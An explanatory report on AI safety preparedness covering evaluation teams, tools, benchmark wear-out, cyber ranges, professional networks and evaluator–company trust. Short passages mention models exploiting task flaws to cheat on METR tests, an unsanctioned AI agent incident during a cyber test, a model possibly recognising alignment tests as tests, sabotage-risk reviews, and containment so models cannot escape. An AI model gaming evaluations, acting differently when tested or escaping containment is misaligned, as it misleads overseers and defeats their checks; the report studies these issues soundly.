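Running a standard set of tests on each new model is similar to production-line work in that the same people repeat the same steps, and their coordination slips after a long gap. If Benkard's rate of forgetting applied, a team that ran its full procedure once a year would start each run with 61% of its earlier experience, compared with 88% for a team that ran it every quarter. Teams therefore have good reason to rehearse between real runs.

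The numbers from factories are a poor guide to research groups, which rarely make the same thing twice and whose output nobody can measure in hours per unit. Research groups write more down, which should slow forgetting, but a few people often hold most of the knowledge, so turnover should hurt a research group more than it hurt the shipyards. AISI's early posts of 12 to 24 months carried this risk. An institute that hired only on those terms would have to replace between half and all of its staff every year if nobody renewed.

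### From ten people to forty

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who are doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a team that grows from ten people to forty goes from 45 pairs to 780.

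Forty people can work in five teams of eight so that they don't all need to communicate directly with one another. Each team has 28 links between pairs of members, and the five team leaders have another ten between them, for a total of 150 links instead of 780. However, the five leaders spend much of their time managing, and news travels more slowly, since a surprising result in one team may have to pass through two leaders before it reaches someone in another.

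Hiring many people at once can immediately reduce a team's output, because experienced staff have to train them. Suppose an evaluation team of ten hires thirty people. For the first three months, each newcomer does a quarter of a full job and takes up 30% of an experienced colleague's time. The newcomers together do the work of 7.5 people, but training them takes up the time of nine of the original ten, so the team's output falls from ten full jobs to 8.5. If each newcomer took up only 20% of a colleague's time, output would rise to 11.5. After three months, the larger team's output could approach forty, less the time spent on coordination.

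With these invented numbers, the hiring is a mistake if the work is due in three months but worthwhile if it is due in a year. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid, who simulated software projects in 1989, found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. AISI grew more slowly than the example. At a net three hires a month, it would have had about nine people in their first three months, alongside thirty or more colleagues who could help them.

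### When organisations close

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, was one of the first academic centres for research on AI risk. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. More donations could not have fixed its problems with the university, because FHI was not free to raise or spend money.

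Many of FHI's staff continued their work elsewhere. Bostrom set up a new research organisation, and Toby Ord moved to another group at Oxford. Others had left long before, including Brundage and Jade Leung, who both later joined OpenAI. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's latest role in September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The expertise FHI had built in its staff therefore outlasted it, but junior researchers lost a place that would pay them to spend years on questions few other departments would support.

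OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company announced it in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as its leaders, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other teams. Leike said that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. He went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and several former colleagues joined him there. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

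In this case the group's skills stayed in the field, and some of its members stayed together. They could not take the promised computing power with them, and OpenAI lost a team whose leaders could argue for safety work inside the company. If OpenAI had suddenly needed more alignment work that summer, there would have been as many alignment experts in the world as before, but fewer in a position to act on its models.

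Both groups depended on a larger institution that could close them for its own reasons. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside FHI and faced the same risk until it became an independent non-profit in 2021. It was still operating when FHI closed in 2024.

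## Research tools, tests and infrastructure

Evaluators need tests, software to run them, a safe place to do so, and access to models and computing power, whereas FHI's philosophers could continue their work elsewhere with little equipment. AISI says in its *Engineering Playbook*, a public guide to evaluation equipment, that much of the work is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to start from scratch.

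The equipment falls into four layers, which age in different ways.

| Layer | Examples | Who keeps it going | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software for running evaluations | Inspect | AISI and outside contributors | Other software changes and breaks it |
| Tools for studying a model's internals | TransformerLens, Gemma Scope | Open-source developers and AI companies | Some parts fit only one model |
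| Test sets and simulated environments | SWE-bench Verified, Zero Energy | Whoever built them | Models become able to pass them, or have seen the answers |
| Computing power and model access | Rented chips, API accounts | Cloud and AI companies | A contract ends or a company withdraws a model |

### Software that others build on

Inspect is a free toolkit that AISI released in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up a test, run different models through it, score the results and keep detailed logs. Allaire, who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that more than 50 people had contributed to it by November 2024. AISI now counts more than 240 contributors. That total can't fall when people stop contributing, so the pace of new releases is a better sign of current activity. The release history in *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists eight versions between 3 and 20 May.

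Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, launched with dozens of them in November 2024. It had more than 90 by September 2025 and now has over 200. Each new test gives people another reason to use Inspect, and some of those users add tests of their own. METR has built a platform on top of Inspect for larger evaluations and also contributes code to Inspect. This kind of compounding growth is rare among research tools, and most individual tests don't have it.

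The same growth made other software redundant. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR replaced Vivaria, which it had developed in 2023, with Inspect when it updated its time-horizon test in January. To check that the change would not distort its results, METR (2026) ran five models through the same tasks on both systems. Two models scored significantly higher on Vivaria, but the time-horizon estimates stayed within the earlier margins of error, so METR could keep its tasks. New evaluators can now use Inspect instead of building their own framework.

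Free software needs paid maintenance. Arcadia Impact, which manages Inspect Evals, expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff when it had asked for 3.0. It had about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review contributions promptly. A further $50,000 from individual grantmakers covered the shortfall for those three months and brought the budget to £90,000. At that rate, a full team would cost £360,000 a year, slightly less than METR's top advertised salary.

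Without such a team, the collection would deteriorate even if nobody changed it. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of software that some of the evaluations depend on, those evaluations stopped working. Other updates change how a test behaves without anyone noticing, which is worse because the test still produces a score. Users told Arcadia that they didn't always trust the tests and ran their own checks, duplicating each other's work. They also sometimes needed an answer within about 24 hours. A demand spike would bring many such requests at once, and a team already behind under normal demand could not handle them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, who contributed $10,000, argued that a large funder should give hundreds of thousands or millions.

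### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of only testing its answers. TransformerLens, an open-source software library that Neel Nanda started in 2022, lets them read and change a language model's internal values while it processes text. Developers have to adapt the library to new model designs, but they can reuse most of the code.

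Other tools have to be rebuilt for each model. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that researchers train to separate a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took roughly 15% as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Researchers anywhere could use them without training their own, but mainly on Gemma 2.

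In an emergency involving a new model, autoencoders for that model would probably not exist yet, although the library and the skill needed to train them would. Training them requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so if the model is unreleased, the company that owns it would usually have to do the training.

### Building a set of tests

Building a set of tests takes a lot of work. METR's time-horizon suite requires tasks of many lengths, a human completion time for each, and a way to score a model's attempt. Checking tasks can take months, even after they have been written. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, all 73 additions came from an existing collection and had been left out of the first version because they had not yet passed METR's quality checks.

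Timing human experts on test tasks is the step that gets slower as models improve, because better models need longer tasks. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator has thirty tasks, wants three experts to attempt each one, and pays $100 an hour. If each task takes eight hours, the timing costs $72,000, and ninety experts working at once could finish in a day. If each task takes 160 hours, the timing costs $1.44 million and takes at least four weeks, however many experts the evaluator hires. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build much longer ones.

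Evaluators can save time by estimating how long an expert would need for a task instead of measuring it. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), indicates that this shortcut affects the trend in models' time horizons much less than the horizons themselves. The rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Taking account of failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A suite built quickly can therefore still show how fast models are improving, but it is a poor basis for a law that applies above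 a fixed level of ability.

Automatic scoring is quick to run but hard to get right. In SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, a model gets a real bug report and has to fix the code. One set of checks fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and another tests whether anything else has broken. In one problem, the checks required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

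OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many errors remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

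OpenAI could have paid for six reviewers per problem at the start, but it could not have used o3's failures to decide where they should look, because o3 did not yet exist. Some flaws stand out only once models can solve most of the sound problems. METR also had to correct its suite after releasing it. Ten months after first publishing the suite, it had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat.

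| Step | What money can speed up | What still takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | More authors can work in parallel | Trying out each task and revising it |
| Timing experts | More experts can work in parallel | The length of the longest task |
| Automating the scoring | More engineers | Waiting for the task to be final |
| Checking for errors | More reviewers | Flaws that only stronger models expose |

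### How quickly tests wear out

A pass-or-fail test is most informative when models pass it some of the time. If every model scores 0%, or every model scores 100%, the test can't show which one is more capable.

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, have passed through this middle stage at very different speeds. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model completed it in six, so the range could still distinguish between the two versions after it was first completed.

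AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even so, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

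| Test | Start of useful life | End | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Release, August 2024 | OpenAI stops reporting it, February 2026 | 18 months |
| METR's January suite | Release, January 2026 | Warning about results above 16 hours, May 2026 | About 4 months for the strongest models |
| The Last Ones | First full success, April 2026 | Models break the much harder Zero Energy, November 2026 | About 7 months |
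| Zero Energy | September 2026 at the earliest | GPT-6.2 Astra solves it in every run, November 2026 | About 2 months at most |

The dates for the two ranges involve some judgement. The Last Ones was already useful before April for measuring how many of its 32 steps a model could complete. The September date assumes that AISI began work on Zero Energy after its April report. Zero Energy still has some use because models differ in speed, with GPT-6.2 Astra typically taking 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6. Zero Energy could also show when less capable models, including ones that anyone can download, reach the same level.

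SWE-bench Verified may have stopped being useful before OpenAI abandoned it. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the final six months. The problems the audit found to be flawed make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. Models had also been trained on some of the answers, because the problems come from public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. Publishing a test lets other evaluators reuse it, but also makes it more likely to end up in training data.

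Test results can also be unreliable when a model cheats. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tasks.

In the stock equation, the decay rate is one divided by the average life in years. An average life of 18 months means a decay rate of 67% a year, and an average of four months means 300%. A team that produces ten tests a year would have about 15 useful ones at any time in the first case and about three in the second. No other part of preparedness capacity in the earlier sections decays that fast.

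Evaluators can estimate a test's life in advance if they know how quickly models are improving. Let h be the length of task that the best model can complete today, H the longest task length at which the suite is still reliable, and D the time in which h doubles. Then

useful life = D × log₂(H/h)

In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR's suite turned out to be reliable up to 16 hours, three times as long, so time horizons could double about 1.6 times before reaching that limit. METR estimated the doubling time, D, at 131 days using models since 2023 and 89 days using models since 2024. By the formula, time horizons would therefore reach the suite's limit 140 to 207 days after the release of Opus 4.5, between mid-April and mid-June 2026. METR issued its warning in May, within that range.

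Keeping the suite useful for one more year would require tasks seven to seventeen times as long, or about 110 to 270 hours each, so a single attempt would take an expert three to seven weeks of full-time work. In November METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of the accompanying paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

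### Keeping up the supply

If a test takes B months to build and stays useful for U months, a field needs B/U projects under way at once to always have one working test. If a test took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and stayed useful for 18 months, as SWE-bench Verified did, one team would be busy a little over a quarter of the time. If it stayed useful for only two months, the field would need two or three teams working continuously, and they would have to begin before the current test failed. A funder who waits for models to beat a test before paying for its successor leaves a gap of at least five months.

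Some of these projects can reuse earlier work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Researchers keep discovering vulnerabilities, so a team that has the procedure for turning them into tests can keep refreshing the benchmark. AISI could likewise make Zero Energy harder by adding active defenders, which the published runs did not include.

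Parts of a test suite can also become too easy at different times. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, covers individual hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, which leaves room for later models to improve. An evaluator would do better to replace the first two groups of challenges and keep the third.

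Another option is to build tests well above models' current ability. A very hard test gives no information at first, since every model fails it, but it is ready when a model suddenly improves. AISI tried this with Zero Energy but misjudged how much harder the test had to be. It is unclear whether AI can do more of the work of building tests, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

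### Computing power

Once a test exists, running it can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median cost of $168 a run, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) did its testing in four days. Evaluators can save more with AISI's free tool optstop, which stops an evaluation where the results are already precise enough and continues it where they are uncertain. Other work, such as METR's $400,000 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, costs far more.

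Computing power is easier to buy than experienced people's time, because rented chips of the same type are interchangeable. But the number of chips in the world's data centres hardly changes within a month, and customers with long contracts have already reserved many of them. If AI capabilities jumped, more companies would want chips just when evaluators needed them too, and an evaluator without a reservation might have to outbid those companies or wait. API account limits can be just as much of an obstacle. OpenAI had to raise METR's limit tenfold during the July investigation, and a developer with less reason to cooperate might have taken longer.

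Evaluators can reserve chips in advance, but idle chips are expensive. If a cluster costs $1 million a month and an emergency comes once every five years, keeping the cluster empty would cost $60 million per emergency. If researchers instead use it for ordinary experiments and agree to stop when an emergency begins, the only loss is the interruption to their work. A research group with a busy cluster and a rule about who can take it over in an emergency is therefore better prepared than one with a larger emergency fund.

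Testing a model that can break into a hardened network also requires an environment it can't escape, and AISI's playbook advises matching the containment to the danger of the work. In October AISI described recent security changes to its own testing environment and the work that remained, and it has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test. An evaluator that rents chips on the first day of an emergency would still have to build and check this containment before using them for dangerous tests.

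Outside researchers can also lose access to a model. METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some older models were no longer publicly available. Outsiders can't rerun a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn, even if they have enough computing power. They also need the developer's consent to access unreleased models.

### Losing buildings and losing scientists

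In the 1930s and 1940s, German and Austrian universities lost many scientists to Nazi dismissals and then buildings and equipment to Allied bombing. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of these two losses. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to how productive a department was, so he could estimate their effects more reliably than if departments had lost staff or funding because they were weak.

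Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its physical capital. Departments that lost buildings recovered in the long run, but those that lost scientists did not. Losing the most outstanding scientists was especially damaging.

For AI safety, this suggests that losing an evaluation team would be harder to recover from than losing its tests. If AISI lost its Zero Energy range, the people who built it could build another in months, and they need a harder one anyway. If those people left, the range would soon be obsolete, and their successors would first have to learn how to design a replacement.

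The comparison is weaker for computing power. Science in the 1930s depended much less on expensive equipment than it does now, and an interpretability team without chips can do very little. *War and Science in Ukraine*, a study by Ganguli and Waldinger, covers a more recent case, in which 22% of top universities had suffered physical destruction and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Ukrainian scientists' output of papers had fallen by about 10%, but it will take years to see which of the losses last.

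## Professional networks

An evaluation team with good tests and enough chips may still need unpublished information. Suppose a new model behaves oddly in a test, and an engineer at another company saw the same thing last month but never wrote it up. To learn from her, the team has to know to ask her, she has to be willing to talk, and the team has to decide whether to believe her. A mutual colleague can help with all three by pointing the team to her and vouching for each side to the other.

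### Strong ties, weak ties and bridges

Two people have a strong tie if they are close and a weak tie if they are only acquainted. According to earlier research summarised in *Dormant Ties* (Levin, Walter and Murnighan, 2011), weak ties bring new information with little effort. Strong ties bring trust and a shared way of thinking, which makes advice easier to use. A bridge is a tie between groups that otherwise have little contact.

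*The not so forbidden triad* found in simulations that new information came through bridges, the ties between otherwise separate groups, whether they were strong or weak, and that strong bridges were more useful. Sociologists had long expected bridges to be weak, because close friends tend to meet each other's friends. The paper tested this theory's assumptions on 56 real networks, found that some of them often fail, and used more realistic ones in its simulations. For an evaluator, a strong bridge might be a former teammate who now works at an AI company. An acquaintance there could say who runs the company's testing, but would probably hesitate to mention that a safeguard failed last week.

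### How fast bridges decay

The sociologist Ronald Burt measured how long working relationships last among 345 bankers in one large organisation. *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts* (Raeder, Lizardo et al., 2011) describes the design. Once a year for four years, the bankers named colleagues they had had "frequent and substantial business contact" with over the previous year. On average, fewer than 35% of one year's ties remained the next year. About nine in ten bridges disappeared within a year. To keep ten bridges, a banker would have had to build about nine new ones every year. In the stock equation, losing nine in ten each year is a decay rate of about 230% a year, comparable to that of the tests that wear out fastest.

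New ties were the most fragile, which Burt called the "liability of newness". *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network* (2007) gives figures for a similar pattern in phone calls. Fewer than 40% of ties survived 15 days, but more than 20% survived a year. The share still alive at age t was roughly proportional to t^(−0.25), so a tie of age t lasts a further time s with probability

(1 + s/t)^(−0.25)

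By this formula, a month-old tie has a 53% chance of lasting another year, and a year-old tie has an 84% chance. The curve agrees with Burt's results, but the data are too coarse to prove its exact form. Older ties may last longer only because the weak ones have already ended, rather than because age strengthens them. Either way, introductions at a single event are poor preparation for an emergency two years away, while contacts that have already lasted several years will probably last until then.

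Later studies mostly agree that bridges are fragile. *Temporal patterns behind the strength of persistent ties* (2017) found that ties were more likely to decay when the two people had few mutual contacts or communicated in bursts. The finding about bursts is only a correlation, but it suggests that ties may be less likely to last between people who talk intensely at one conference a year and hardly at all in between.

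*Investigating and Modeling the Dynamics of Long Ties* (2021) classified each tie by how many steps would separate the two people if they lost their direct connection. Ties with a distance above six lasted longest, followed by ties between people with a mutual contact. Ties with a distance of three or four dissolved fastest. AI safety is a small field, so few of its members are likely to be more than four steps apart, and many of the ties that connect its separate groups may be in the range that dissolved fastest.

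Raeder and colleagues used four weeks of calls among 4.8 million phone users to predict which ties would survive the next four weeks. How often one person called the other, how evenly the calls went both ways and how long the tie had lasted were much better predictors than mutual contacts. If professional ties behave the same way, two evaluators in different organisations can maintain a link between their organisations by staying in regular contact, for instance by checking each other's tests every month.

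A tie that has dropped out of use may still have value. The bankers in Burt's study had only stopped naming someone, and might still have got a helpful answer by calling. Levin and colleagues asked 224 executives to revive two ties dormant for at least three years, one formerly strong and one formerly weak, by asking for advice on an important project. The advice they got compared well with advice from current contacts. Formerly strong ties were particularly useful, because the trust had survived and the other person had learned new things in the meantime. Ties dormant for longer than three years were no less useful.

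However, the executives chose whom to call, so they could skip anyone who seemed unlikely to help. In an emergency, the one former colleague who knows the system may be busy or bound by a confidentiality agreement with a new employer. Dormant ties can still be useful, so it is worth keeping an up-to-date list of where former colleagues work. The Future of Humanity Institute's former staff, for example, are spread across universities, companies and government.

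### Losing a central person

A few people often have many of the connections in a field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for publication quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. Since nobody could have planned for the deaths, they probably caused the fall.

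When a scientist with forty collaborators dies, each collaborator's output would fall only slightly, but together they would lose the work of two or three people, in addition to the scientist's own. The loss depended more on shared ideas than on physical or social closeness, so Azoulay and colleagues describe the affected group as an "invisible college". MIT News, reporting on a 2008 draft, said that projects already under way did not suffer and that the decline appeared only several years after the death.

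A safety team that lost its leading thinker might therefore get through an emergency the following month without much trouble but weaken later. Losing the person who knows whom to call at each company could hurt the team during the emergency itself, because it would need that knowledge immediately. The study measured publications, so it doesn't show how large such a loss would be.

Organisations can reduce the risk of losing an important connection between groups by having two people maintain it. If each has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, the chance of losing both is 4%, assuming they leave for unrelated reasons. But departures may be linked. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, left in the same month.

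### Shared offices, conferences and joint tests

People in AI safety keep up many of their ties by working in the same buildings. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses several organisations and individual researchers and runs fellowships and workshops. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) plays a similar role in London, where ARENA has taught its course. *Contingent bridge supervision* (Jannace and Burt, 2024) cites a study of Microsoft which found that employees working remotely kept their strong ties within groups, but ties between groups tended to dissolve. A shared office might help preserve ties between organisations because people can keep meeting without arranging it.

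Conferences and retreats bring together people who live in different cities. Some respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey named conferences as a major influence, and Asya, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, has since collected individual accounts. One student, Max, went to a retreat and met a Redwood researcher who offered him a teaching post at Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the area but stayed for six weeks. The post led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know the colleague who later offered him a job.

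Asya asked people who already seemed successful, so their accounts can't show how often a retreat doesn't help. The accounts also concern careers, and there seems to be no study of whether Constellation, LISA or any conference has helped AI safety organisations respond faster to an incident.

These places also share a funder. Asya's team at Coefficient gave away more than $150 million in 2025 for training, outreach and networks. Its largest grantees include Constellation, LISA and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences. If Coefficient changed its priorities, several of the field's meeting places could lose funding in the same year.

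Governments have built their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

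The network's members test models together, mainly to compare and improve their methods. In the first exercise, in 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In the third, which they reported in July 2025, they tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security.

A joint test makes staff in different countries settle practical questions, such as how many attempts a model gets, that could otherwise delay an urgent result later. It also gives each institute a named person to call. But the first exercise used a model that anyone could download, so the members did not have to practise sharing secrets about an unreleased one. The network also cannot prevent turnover. The US centre has changed leaders repeatedly in 2026, and each time its partners have had to rebuild some of their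 ties.

### Whether strangers can work together

Emergency planners often say that a disaster is a bad time to exchange business cards. The response to the Pentagon attack of 11 September 2001 is a well-documented example. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, judged the response mainly a success and credited the responders' strong existing professional relationships and trust, a common command system with defined roles, and a regional approach. Many of the fire and police agencies had worked together before at regional events and in exercises.

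In New York, by contrast, the Commission found that the fire and police departments saw themselves as autonomous and were not prepared to coordinate fully in a major incident. They had served the same city for generations, so a lack of contact can't have been the problem. The comparison is also uneven because the Pentagon is a low building on a site that was fairly easy to secure, while firefighters in New York had to climb burning towers. Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) examined several American emergencies managed under the same kind of command system and likewise found that trust supplemented formal authority.

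Research on temporary groups suggests that prior ties may matter less. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) argued in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* that people who must start work at once quickly decide whom to trust from whatever information they have, especially one another's roles. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who have never met can begin an operation because each knows what the other's job involves and what training it requires. The argument rested largely on earlier literature, so it is more useful for understanding how such trust could work than for estimating how often it does.

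Later work found limits to swift trust. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* followed teams whose members worked in different places and cultures and communicated only by computer. Some seemed to develop swift trust, but it was very fragile and temporary. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* distinguishes swift trust, which people have before they interact, from knowledge-based trust, which develops through interaction. A team of strangers may therefore start well but still need experience with one another to get through its first serious disagreement.

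Professional networks in AI safety depend heavily on clear roles. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses, belongs to an established profession and can join an investigation with a written brief, and others can check whether the break-in worked. "AI auditor" is a much vaguer role, so strangers have little reason to trust someone's conclusions based on the title alone.

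Existing professional relationships matter most when the work involves confidential information or ambiguous evidence. If a model's logs could indicate either a software fault or an attempt to deceive its testers, the investigators have to decide how much to trust one another's judgement, and job titles are little guide to that. They also have to admit what they don't know, which is easier among colleagues who have seen each other make mistakes.

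Evaluators can make swift trust more likely by defining emergency roles in advance. A short document could list who controls access to the model, who keeps the logs and who decides when to stop a test. People from several organisations could then rehearse those roles together, as the Pentagon responders had done. Rehearsing takes a few days a year and lets participants get to know one another a little.

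### What a close network costs

People who talk mostly to each other come to think alike. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) argued that opinion and behaviour vary less within groups than between them, so people with contacts in several groups see options that others miss.

Adding reviewers helps less when they think alike. Suppose three evaluators check a test and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. Now suppose they learned the same methods, so that in 10% of cases none of them would notice the flaw. Each still misses 20% of flaws overall, but the chance that all three miss one rises to about 10%. Adding ten more evaluators with the same training would hardly reduce that chance. A security specialist or statistician from outside the field would probably help more.

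A close network can also keep outsiders away. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up study in which Azoulay and two colleagues looked at whole fields after a leading scientist had died. The leader's collaborators published much less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the leader published 8% more on average. These extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the field. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader. If so, a central person in AI safety may help existing colleagues but discourage newcomers.

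Hiring has the same difficulty. When an employer needs someone within a week, a trusted colleague's recommendation is often the quickest evidence available. But colleagues can recommend only people they know, which would exclude an equally able student who wasn't invited to Max's retreat. Over several urgent hiring rounds, this narrows the circle from which the field draws its staff and adds to the overlap between evaluation organisations that Bak-Coleman criticised. Employers can find candidates outside the network by running open work tests in quiet periods and keeping a list of the people who did well, whom they can contact when they next need to hire urgently.

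## Trust between institutions

Institutional trust exists when one body gives another access, information or authority because it expects the other to be competent, independent and able to keep information confidential. It differs from trust between individuals. An engineer at an AI company may trust a friend at METR but have no right to show her an unreleased model, because only the company can give METR that access. Institutional trust can also outlast a friendship, since a company may keep admitting an evaluator after the two people who first arranged it have left. Public trust is different again, because it would not by itself give METR access to a company's systems.

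The main requirement for trust depends on who is trusting. A company that shares a secret mainly wants the evaluator to keep it. The evaluator needs the company's figures to be complete. Readers of the published report usually can't see the evidence, so they have to believe that the evaluator understood it and felt free to criticise. A company can therefore be satisfied with an evaluator whose report doesn't convince anyone else.

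### Keeping a company's secrets

In February METR (2026) described how it protects confidential information. It sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information only named staff can see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff go through background checks and practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market. Staff shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because enough denials would reveal which one it has.

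A new evaluator could copy these rules within weeks, but it would have no record of following them. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside firm checks the design of security controls on a given date. The more demanding Type II covers how well the controls worked over several months, so a new evaluator couldn't get one in a week, however much money it had.

Even a careful organisation has close calls. In August METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models and run up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security.

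### METR and Anthropic in 2026

METR started with much weaker terms. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR also did not have access to the final version of GPT-4 before release. By 2025, it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it. In reply to readers' questions, Sato listed what had been cut, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that the cuts had not changed the conclusions.

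*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. Some companies had the right to approve the public report under earlier agreements, but none had it in this pilot. However, a company could remove any non-public fact about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the pilot without any public notice, so readers could not tell whether a fifth company had started and then withdrawn.

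In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several weak steps in the argument. Its main concern was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make the results less reliable. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It published its reviews of both the original report and a revised version, with an account of how they differed. METR (2026) did the same in May for a report on automated research. Publishing both reviews helps readers tell whether a criticism disappeared because the company fixed the problem or because the reviewer backed down.

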